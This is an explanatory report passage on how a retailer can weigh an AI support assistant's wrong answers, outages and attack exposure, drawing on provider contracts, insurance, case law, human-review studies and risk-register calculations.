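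Different sellers can make different promises about the same model. A retailer that uses Claude through Bedrock is eligible for AWS's credits, but one that buys the standard tier from Anthropic is not. AWS offers reserved capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a target of 99.5 percent uptime (*Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier*, 2025), although its credits start below 99.9 percent. The 99.9 percent in the SLA is therefore better read as the threshold for credits than as a forecast of uptime.

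Speed guarantees tend not to cover the newest models. Google Cloud's speed commitment covers only the Gemini 2.5 models. OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* excludes GPT-6 Astra from any speed guarantee, while customers of older models may receive credits if they have an eligible enterprise agreement.

### What one missed month is worth

The next table applies the three credit schedules to the retailer's $1,050 bill, assuming each company would charge the same and the outage stops every request.

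| Downtime in a 30-day month | Uptime | AWS credit | Google Cloud credit | Microsoft credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 99.3% | $105 | $105 | $105 |
| 10 hours | 98.6% | $262.50 | $262.50 | $262.50 |
| 48 hours | 93.3% | $1,050 | $525 | $262.50 |

The retailer missed 1,500 conversations in the five-hour outage on a busy Tuesday. If staff handle them later at $4 each, the outage costs $6,000, and the credit covers less than 2 percent of that. A 48-hour outage at the average rate would affect about 6,700 conversations and cost about $27,000. AWS's full refund would cover only 4 percent of that.

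The credits are small because they are based on the price of the model, about a cent per conversation, rather than the conversation's value to the retailer. All three companies make the credit the customer's only remedy for a missed target. Microsoft explicitly excludes compensation for lost revenue and operating costs. At 99.05 percent uptime, which the Uptime Institute reported for the Claude API in early 2026, the retailer would receive $105 under each of the three schedules and nothing under Anthropic's standard tier.

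### What providers promise about security

Security commitments are more specific. OpenAI promises to keep each organisation's data logically separate from that of others, encrypt it in storage and in transit, and limit employees' access to it. It also promises a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in, at least once a year. Under its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI may not use a customer's content to improve the service unless the customer agrees. Data-processing terms that took effect in January 2026 require it to notify the customer of a personal data breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit the company from training models on business customers' content and treat that content as confidential.

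Providers mostly make promises about their own conduct. OpenAI promises to encrypt data and test its defences, which a customer can check, but it doesn't promise to keep every intruder out.

The promises also cover only the provider's own systems. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* defines a security breach as "a breach of Anthropic's security" that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of customers' personal data. When the retailer's faulty order lookup put a stranger's address into a prompt, the provider's security worked as intended, so the leak probably falls outside that definition. A prompt injection that misuses a tool the retailer connected probably falls outside it too. OpenAI's data terms make the customer responsible for its own configuration and design decisions.

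Even a clear breach by the provider leads to limited compensation. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI accepts liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, if it breaks its security commitments, but normally limits the total to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. For the retailer, that is $12,600. If a breach exposed the records of 50,000 of its customers, the limit would work out to about 25 cents per record. A version dated January 2026 keeps the twelve-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms*. Anthropic's commercial terms also limit liability to twelve months' fees, and they exclude indirect losses with no exception for security breaches.

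### What an audit report covers

OpenAI hires an independent auditor every year for a SOC 2 Type II review. The auditor examines whether a company designed suitable controls and whether they worked over a period of time. For example, one of OpenAI's controls is to revoke employees' access promptly when they leave. An auditor could take a sample of former employees and compare the dates they left with the dates their accounts closed.

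A clean report is good evidence about those controls. It doesn't show how often the model invents a returns policy, because nobody checked whether the answers were true. Processing integrity, an optional category in SOC 2, concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately for its stated purpose, which is different from whether a model's answers are correct.

### Who pays under the contract

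Suppose the assistant tells 300 customers that they can return worn shoes, and the retailer honours the promise at a cost of $60 per customer. The retailer loses $18,000 and asks the provider to pay.

The contract gives the retailer almost no protection. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. OpenAI warrants that its services will conform to their documentation in all material respects, but it doesn't warrant that content will be accurate, and it makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs. Even if the retailer proved some other breach of contract, the twelve-month liability cap would normally leave it to bear at least $5,400 of the loss.

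Both companies offer an indemnity, a promise to cover legal claims against another party, but it applies to intellectual property. If the assistant reproduced a copyrighted text and the owner sued the retailer, the provider would generally defend the case. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) remove that protection if the customer ignored safety features or modified the output, among other exceptions. The indemnity doesn't cover a false refund rule, because the rule doesn't infringe copyright. Providers have been extending indemnities to more products. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded that AWS added three services, including two agents, to its generative AI indemnity in August 2026.

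A customer may also have to indemnify the provider. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, the customer must cover claims against OpenAI that relate to the customer's application, and the liability cap doesn't apply to this duty. If one of the retailer's customers sued OpenAI over the assistant's answer, the retailer could have to pay for OpenAI's defence. Anthropic's customers must cover only claims about their inputs and data, or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

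Terms for agents follow the same pattern. OpenAI's November 2026 terms make users of its agentic features responsible for the agents' actions and for any purchases the agents make for them. Users must also monitor their accounts and report payment errors to their bank.

### What courts have decided

In an early case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a grieving customer the wrong refund rule. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said this treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over a statement the customer relied on, and awarded him about C$650, plus interest and fees.

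Air Canada also pointed out that another page of its site gave the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason a customer should know that one page was more trustworthy than another. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to the retailer's refund rule.

Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he was accused of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned about errors. The journalist had also quickly established that the claim was false, and Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was negligent or that he had suffered damage.

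The two cases differed in their facts as well as their results. Air Canada's customer relied on the airline's statement about its own fares and lost money. The journalist had asked a general-purpose assistant about someone else's lawsuit and didn't believe the answer. A warning is therefore likely to help a provider in the second situation more than it would help an operator in Air Canada's.

Some disputes end without a ruling. In August 2025, Meta settled a lawsuit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its AI falsely linking him to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Later that year, Deloitte refunded part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report, but it paid the refund itself because the government's contract was with Deloitte.

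### What insurance covers

An operator can try to insure against the remaining loss. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. That insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. If its insurer adds the broadest exclusion, the retailer could lose cover for harm caused by its assistant's dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products.

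The false refund rule causes only financial loss, which a general liability policy usually doesn't cover even without an AI exclusion. The retailer would need professional liability or technology errors-and-omissions insurance, and would have to check whether the insurer has excluded AI from that policy too.

Specialised cover also exists. In 2025, the startup Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy for losses from AI errors. It pays if a system performs worse than the insurer initially expected, for instance if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 percent. The operator still bears the cost of the expected errors, so if the retailer's assistant normally fails in 0.4 percent of conversations, a policy of this kind wouldn't pay for those 400 failures a month.

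### Should providers guarantee the answers?

Providers can reasonably defend their disclaimers on the grounds that they don't know what customers will do with the output. The same model may write a birthday poem and explain a refund. Its error rate also depends on the customer's prompt, documents and checks. If 0.4 percent of conversations fail and each failure costs the retailer $10, the expected loss is 4 cents per conversation, about four times what the retailer pays for the model. A provider that covered this loss would have to charge far more, including to customers whose errors cost nothing.

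Pandit and colleagues respond that users are given duties they can't fulfil, because the provider controls the training, the hidden instructions and the filters, while users can only change the prompt. They consider some of the terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law, especially those that let a provider change the service at will or avoid liability for poor performance. They also argue that either the services can't achieve good quality or the providers are avoiding their responsibilities. A third possibility is that a service is good enough for many uses, but nobody can promise its accuracy for a use they don't know about.

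The criticism is strongest for consumers. The retailer can reduce the harm by testing the assistant, supplying its returns policy and putting a payment gate behind it. But Anthropic requires business customers to tell their users not to rely on factual statements without checking them independently. That is awkward for the retailer, which runs the assistant so that customers don't have to look up the returns policy themselves. After *Moffatt*, it also can't assume that such a notice would protect it.

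Providers could make narrower promises about things they control. OpenAI already sells Scale Tier capacity for a specific version of a model. If an update materially reduces the service's functionality, its May 2025 agreement gives customers five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide whether to terminate. It is unclear whether a higher rate of false answers would count as reduced functionality. A large customer could try to negotiate a clearer clause, such as a right to leave without penalty if the error rate on an agreed set of questions doubles.

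## How should hallucination and downtime enter a risk assessment?

Contracts reimburse only a small part of the cost of a wrong answer or an outage, so the retailer has to work out what it could lose and whether it can accept that loss. A risk assessment records what can go wrong, how often, at what cost, and who has to act.

### What the main frameworks require

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide, defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. Its seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system list "valid and reliable" separately from "secure and resilient". Reliability means correct operation under the expected conditions of use, while resilience means withstanding unexpected events or degrading safely. The invented refund rule is therefore a failure of reliability, and a five-hour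 outage mostly concerns resilience.

NIST recommends that organisations document the losses AI errors could cause them, estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, plan for failures of high-risk systems they buy from others, and make someone responsible for switching off a system that does not work as intended. NIST does not set an acceptable level of risk, so where no law or industry rule sets one, the organisation has to define its own.

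In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next version of its AI Risk Management Framework, called the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps the same structure and focuses more on generative AI and agents. An assessment based on the 2023 version should need little rework.

NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI lists twelve risks, with separate entries for confabulation and information security. The information security entry mentions availability only as something a cyberattack may compromise, and none of the twelve risks clearly covers an ordinary outage. The profile includes only risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, so an operator who used it as a complete checklist would leave out downtime.

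Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for high-risk systems. It requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but sets no numerical thresholds. Robustness includes resilience to errors and faults, for which the article suggests backup plans. Cybersecurity covers attempts by outsiders to alter the system's behaviour. The duty falls on whoever develops the system or puts it into service under their own name, so an operator that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model can be responsible.

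The article doesn't apply yet. Under a regulation the European Union adopted in 2026, it will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review explains, so a shop's support assistant would normally fall outside it. Systems on the market before the starting date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

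Financial firms in the EU must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Under DORA, a bank stays fully responsible for its obligations when it buys technology services from outside. It must keep a register of those contracts, assess whether it depends too heavily on one supplier, and have an exit plan for services that support critical or important functions. A hosted language model would normally count as a technology service under these rules. DORA's incident rules concern events that compromise the security of a firm's systems, so they fit outages and attacks much better than false statements from a system that is working normally. A bank needs to cover those statements, such as a loan condition invented by its assistant, elsewhere in its risk assessment.

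### Start from the decision

NIST notes that confabulation does harm when people believe the false content and act on it, so the assessment should begin with what happens after the assistant replies. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers often draw a system's boundary around only the mechanism and its direct users, and so miss failures that arise in the wider setting, which for the retailer includes the customer's kitchen.

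| Output | Decision it feeds | Cost if it is wrong | Who could notice in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date | Whether a customer stays at home | A wasted afternoon and a complaint | The customer, from the courier's messages |
| Returns rule | Whether a customer sends shoes back | About $50 if the retailer honours it | Hardly anyone |
| Proposed refund | Whether the payment system pays | Up to $100 | The payment gate |
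| Advice on cleaning products | What a customer mixes in a bucket | An injury | Nobody |

A single accuracy figure for the assistant would combine all four rows. The table also shows that more accuracy would help least with refunds. The gate already checks proposed refunds, so proposing fewer wrong ones would save the retailer little money.

### Rates for mistakes and outages, a ceiling for attacks

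Wrong answers and outages will happen every month, so the retailer can estimate their rate and budget for them as running costs. Attacks have no comparable rate, because anyone who finds a working method can repeat it, so the retailer should record the largest loss its controls allow.

**Wrong answers.** Let N be the number of conversations in a month, r the failure rate, a the share of failures that someone acts on, and c the average cost when they do. Then

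expected loss = N × r × a × c.

The retailer's sample of conversations had a failure rate of 0.4 percent, which would mean 400 failures in 100,000 conversations a month. If customers act on a fifth of these failures and each one costs $50, the loss is 80 × $50 = $4,000 a month.

Severe errors need their own line. Suppose one of the 3,000 sampled conversations contained dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products.

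If the provider is down 1 percent of the time, the assistant is unavailable for 7.2 hours in a 720-hour month and misses about 1,000 conversations. Staff can handle these on overtime at $6 each, compared with $4 for routine work, for a total cost of about $6,000 a month.

That figure assumes outages are spread evenly over day and night. If they all came on busy afternoons, with 300 conversations an hour, the cost would be about $13,000. The original figure also assumes the retailer has enough staff. During a five-hour outage on a busy afternoon, 1,500 customers would write in, but twenty people who each handle eight conversations an hour could deal with only 800. The other 700 would wait or give up, and the retailer would lose some of their business. One long outage can therefore cost more than several short ones with the same total length.

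**Attacks.** The payment gate limits each refund to $100. A total limit of $5,000 a day would be the safest choice, but suppose the assistant pays 150 honest refunds a day at an average of $50. That adds up to $7,500, so the limit would cut off the last third of customers. The retailer instead allows 200 refunds a day. The most an attacker can take through the gate is then

200 × $100 = $20,000 a day.

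This holds even if a thief steals hundreds of customer accounts and forges their return records, provided the gate counts refunds one at a time and no other program can pay out money. The total loss also depends on how quickly someone notices. If staff compare refunds with the goods in the warehouse every day, the attack should end after one day. If nobody checks from Friday evening to Monday morning, it can cost $60,000 or more. A daily comparison that includes weekends may therefore be worth more than a lower cap.

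The attacker would also use up the day's 200 refunds, so honest customers would wait for staff, and 150 of them, at $6 each, would add $900. Theft of customers' data needs a separate entry because the gate doesn't prevent it. The upper limit for that entry is the number of records that one hijacked conversation can reach. If the order lookup takes the account number from the login, the conversation can reach only one customer's records.

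The retailer shouldn't add these figures together, because the $4,000 and the $6,000 are averages it can budget for, while the $20,000 is a maximum for an event that may never happen. It should consider the maximum separately and check whether the business could absorb it.

### How many errors do human reviewers catch?

Many organisations have a person check the AI's answers for errors. Experiments suggest this works less well than people expect, especially when errors are rare or the AI's answer looks plausible.

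In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, and NIST lists it under a separate risk from confabulation.

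Experts in other fields have the same difficulty. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave business consultants a problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Consultants who worked without AI were right about 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 70 percent for those with access to GPT-4.

Rare errors are also harder to catch because people more often miss things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The exact figures won't carry over to reading text, but the retailer's bad replies are rarer still, at one in 250.

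*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Working together tended to help when people outperformed the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments used older systems than today's, and better models could make the problem worse because reviewers who see fewer errors have less reason to stay alert.

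Checking every conversation about returns would also cost the retailer more than it saved. The 20,000 monthly conversations about returns contain 240 of the 400 failures. At one minute per conversation, a full check would take 333 hours and cost $10,000 at $30 an hour. If reviewers caught 70 percent of the failures, they would prevent 168 of them. Each failure costs $10 on average, since customers act on only a fifth, so the retailer would save $1,680.

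Selective review does better. Suppose the 1,000 replies with the lowest confidence scores contain half of the 240 failures. Checking these replies costs $500. Reviewers now encounter an error in about one reply in eight, which should help them stay attentive. If they catch 80 percent of the errors, they prevent 96 failures and save $960.

The retailer can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting known errors, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into the scans that baggage screeners check. If staff find 35 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 55 to 80 percent. Putting the order record and the returns policy beside the draft also helps, because reviewers can then compare the reply with a source rather than judge whether it sounds right.

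### Choosing controls

Each control should reduce a particular entry in the assessment. Suppose using fixed sentences to state the refund and return rules cuts failures in conversations about returns from 240 to 40 a month. The total, including the 160 failures in other conversations, falls to 200, or 0.2 percent, and the expected loss falls to $2,000. The control has a one-off cost and, unlike a reviewer, doesn't become less reliable through fatigue.

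For questions about cleaning products, the retailer can have the software show the text of the product's label instead of the model's answer. The software has to recognise these questions, and it will miss some that customers word unusually. This control therefore makes severe errors rarer but can't rule them out.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three general strategies. Fault avoidance means building a component so carefully that it hardly ever fails, which they consider infeasible at present for high-stakes AI. Fault tolerance means catching errors before they do harm, for example with a simple conventional program that guards the AI component. Failure management means steering the remaining failures towards safe outcomes, as when a faulty train stops. The payment gate is such a guard, and handing a conversation to staff is a way of failing safely.

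### Stop or continue when a check is down?

Some controls improve one property but worsen another. For example, the retailer's safety filter is down for 3.6 hours a month, during which about 500 customers write in. Stopping the assistant for that time sends them all to staff and costs $3,000. If the filter normally catches five wrong answers in every 1,000 replies, letting the assistant continue without it would release two or three more wrong answers a month, which would cost about $25.

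For ordinary mistakes, then, the assistant should keep running while the filter is down. The calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can time an attack for the outage, so the retailer has to check what other protection remains. If the order lookup still limits each conversation to the customer's own records and the gate still limits refunds, an attacker gains little. If only the filter keeps an internal price list out of public replies, the assistant should stop, or the software should remove the list from the prompt.

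Stopping an AI system isn't always the safe choice. A hospital that used an assistant to sort patients' urgent messages could do more harm by leaving them unread than by sorting them without a filter. Such a service needs a person or a simpler program that can take over at once.

### Fall back to a weaker model?

During an outage, the retailer could send customers to a second provider's cheaper model. Suppose that model fails in 2 percent of conversations, and that a tenth of the first provider's downtime has a cause that also stops the second. Of the 1,000 conversations affected in a month, about 100 arrive when both models are down, so they go to staff. Another 180 are about returns and also go to staff, because the retailer has not tested the second model on returns. The second model answers the remaining 720 and fails in about 14, which costs $144. Staff handle the other 280 for $1,680,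 so the month's downtime costs about $1,800 instead of $6,000.

The retailer should set a maximum failure rate for the fallback model as well as comparing costs. A conversation costs $6 when staff handle it and a wrong answer costs $10 on average, so a comparison of costs alone would favor a model that is wrong 59 percent of the time over staff. But at that failure rate, customers would stop believing the assistant, many would contact staff anyway, and the $10 average would no longer hold.

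The weaker model may also be easier to hijack. That doesn't raise the $20,000 ceiling, because the same gate applies to both models, but any protection that depended on the first model's training is lost.

### Retry or hand over to a person?

Retrying makes sense when a request fails with a clear error and repeating it does no harm, as with a question about opening hours. It doesn't make sense for a refund that may already have gone through.

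Retrying a question after a checker has rejected the answer is different, because the rejection suggests that the question is difficult. If a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong and the checker catches 80 percent of the errors, about 2 percent of the released answers are wrong. If the model then retries the 80 rejected questions and gets half of them right, the checker catches 32 of the 40 new errors and misses 8. The software therefore releases another 48 answers, of which 8, or one in six, are wrong.

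The retry is still cheaper for ordinary questions, because it saves 48 conversations with staff, worth $288, and the 8 wrong answers cost about $80. But if the question is about product safety, a one-in-six chance of a false answer is far too high, and a person should take over after the first rejection. Even for ordinary questions, the retailer should stop after one retry, because the remaining questions are the hardest.

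### The risk register

A risk register is a table where an organisation records its risks, controls and the people responsible. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) introduces draft guidance on expressing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other business risks. The refund assistant's register might look like this.

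| Entry | Before controls | Control | After controls | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wrong answers | 400 a month; $4,000 | Code writes all statements about refunds and returns | 200 a month; $2,000 | Head of support |
| Dangerous product advice | Seen once in 3,000 conversations; no reliable cost | Label text replaces the model's answer | Rarer; staff investigate every case | Product safety manager |
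| Provider outage | 7.2 hours a month; $6,000 | Second model for simple questions, staff for the rest | $1,800 | Head of IT |
| Fraudulent refunds | No limit below the balance of the account | Gate with limits; daily comparison with the warehouse | At most $20,000 a day | Finance director |
| Theft of customers' data | Every customer's records | Account number comes from the login | One customer's records per stolen login | Head of security |

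In an organisation where the security team keeps the only register, the first three rows might never appear.

### The same error rate in drafting and dosing

The formula for expected loss can also run backwards, to turn a tolerable loss L into the highest acceptable failure rate:

r ≤ L / (N × a × c).

If the retailer will accept a loss of $5,000 a month from ordinary wrong answers, its limit on the failure rate is 5,000/(100,000 × 0.2 × 50), or 0.5 percent. The first sample's upper bound, about 0.65 percent, exceeds this limit. Suppose the retailer introduces the fixed sentences and then finds 6 failures in a new sample of 3,000 conversations. The estimated rate is now 0.2 percent and the upper bound about 0.4 percent, so the retailer can accept the assistant for this use.

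For other uses, an error rate of 0.4 percent can be trivial or intolerable. Suppose the retailer's copywriters use a model to draft 1,000 product descriptions a month, and 4 contain a mistake. An editor reads every description anyway and catches 2. Correcting the other 2 after publication costs $20 each, so the monthly loss is $40. A model that made ten times as many errors might still be worth using.

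Suppose a hospital uses a model with the same failure rate to calculate 1,000 doses of medicine a day. Four doses a day will be wrong. If a pharmacist catches 90 percent of the mistakes, about 12 wrong doses a month will still reach patients. If one in 20 of these causes serious injury, the hospital can expect about seven serious injuries a year. For the hospital to expect no more than one serious injury every ten years, the model's failure rate would have to be about 70 times lower, or about 1 in 18,000.

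The hospital could hardly show such a rate by testing, because it would need about 55,000 representative cases without a failure, each checked by an expert, and would have to start again whenever the model changed. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone is insufficient "for anything more than everyday risks". The hospital should have a conventional program calculate the dose from the patient's weight and an approved table, and refuse any dose above the maximum. A model could still find the weight in the notes, if a nurse confirmed the number before the program used it.

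Comparing the result with existing practice is also useful because pharmacists and shop staff make mistakes too. NIST recommends some human baseline but warns that this is hard to establish, because AI systems carry out tasks differently from people. An assistant that is wrong less often than staff can still do more damage if its mistakes are stranger or if it repeats the same one to hundreds of customers.

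### Do these figures give false precision?

The $4,000 figure looks precise but arguably rests on guesses. The failure rate comes from 12 observed failures, and nobody has measured how many customers act on a false answer. The oracle may also misjudge outcomes, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* notes that such errors can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

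The objection is right about the single number, and the remedy is to calculate with a range for each uncertain input. The 95 percent interval for the failure rate runs from 0.2 to 0.7 percent. Suppose the retailer thinks customers act on 10 to 30 percent of wrong answers, at an average cost of $30 to $80. The monthly loss is then between $600 and $16,800. Both ends are unlikely, because several inputs would have to be extreme at the same time.

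The retailer can settle some decisions even with such a wide range. Reviewing all conversations about returns would prevent 168 of 400 failures, or 42 percent of the loss, for $10,000. That would pay for itself only if wrong answers cost more than about $23,800 a month. This is above the top of the range, so the retailer can reject the option with some confidence. Selective review would prevent 24 percent of the loss for $500 and break even at about $2,100, which is well inside the range. Before committing to it, the retailer could phone 50 customers who received a wrong answer and ask what they did next.

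The range for dangerous product advice is too wide to use in a budget. One case in 3,000 conversations is compatible with anything from about 1 to 185 cases a month. If one case in 100 led to an injury that cost $200,000, the expected loss would be somewhere between $1,700 and $370,000 a month. The retailer should therefore write "not measurable" in the register and choose the control by how bad the outcome would be. NIST advises organisations to document risks that they can't measure, and says that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean it is either high or low.

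An average also doesn't show how losses are distributed. Eighty $50 losses a month and a 1-in-250 monthly chance of losing $1 million both average $4,000 a month, but only the second could close a small business. The figures also count only what the retailer pays. They omit, for example, the loss to a customer who throws away a receipt after a false answer and never complains. The register should state whose losses it includes.

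Rough numbers with ranges are more useful than labels such as "high", "medium" and "low", provided the retailer records where each number came from. Labels would avoid false precision, but they rely on the same guesses in a form that nobody can check. The retailer also can't tell from a "medium" rating whether a $10,000 control is worth buying.

### When to reassess

An assessment describes one version of the assistant in one set of conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recommends stating in advance which changes in the service, its use or its measurement require a new assessment. The retailer could use changes like these as triggers. For security, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems.

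| Trigger | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| The provider changes the model, or staff change the prompt | Tests a new sample before sending all customers to the new version |
| A monthly sample of 3,000 contains more than 8 failures | Looks for the cause and limits the assistant to simple questions meanwhile |
| Staff adopt a new definition of failure, or a new automated judge | Judges an old sample again, so that the rates stay comparable |
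| Downtime exceeds 15 hours in a month | Recalculates the cost and reviews the choice of provider |
| The assistant receives a new tool or permission | Works out the new maximum loss before switching it on |
| Someone reports a dangerous answer | Withdraws the assistant from that topic the same day |

The new-tool trigger is easy to overlook because nothing has gone wrong when it occurs. If the retailer lets the assistant issue gift cards of up to $500, its error rate may stay at 0.2 percent and its uptime at 99 percent, but $20,000 is no longer the most an attacker can take in a day. The person who approves the new tool should therefore also be able to refuse it, and the register should name whoever has the authority to switch the assistant off at a weekend.
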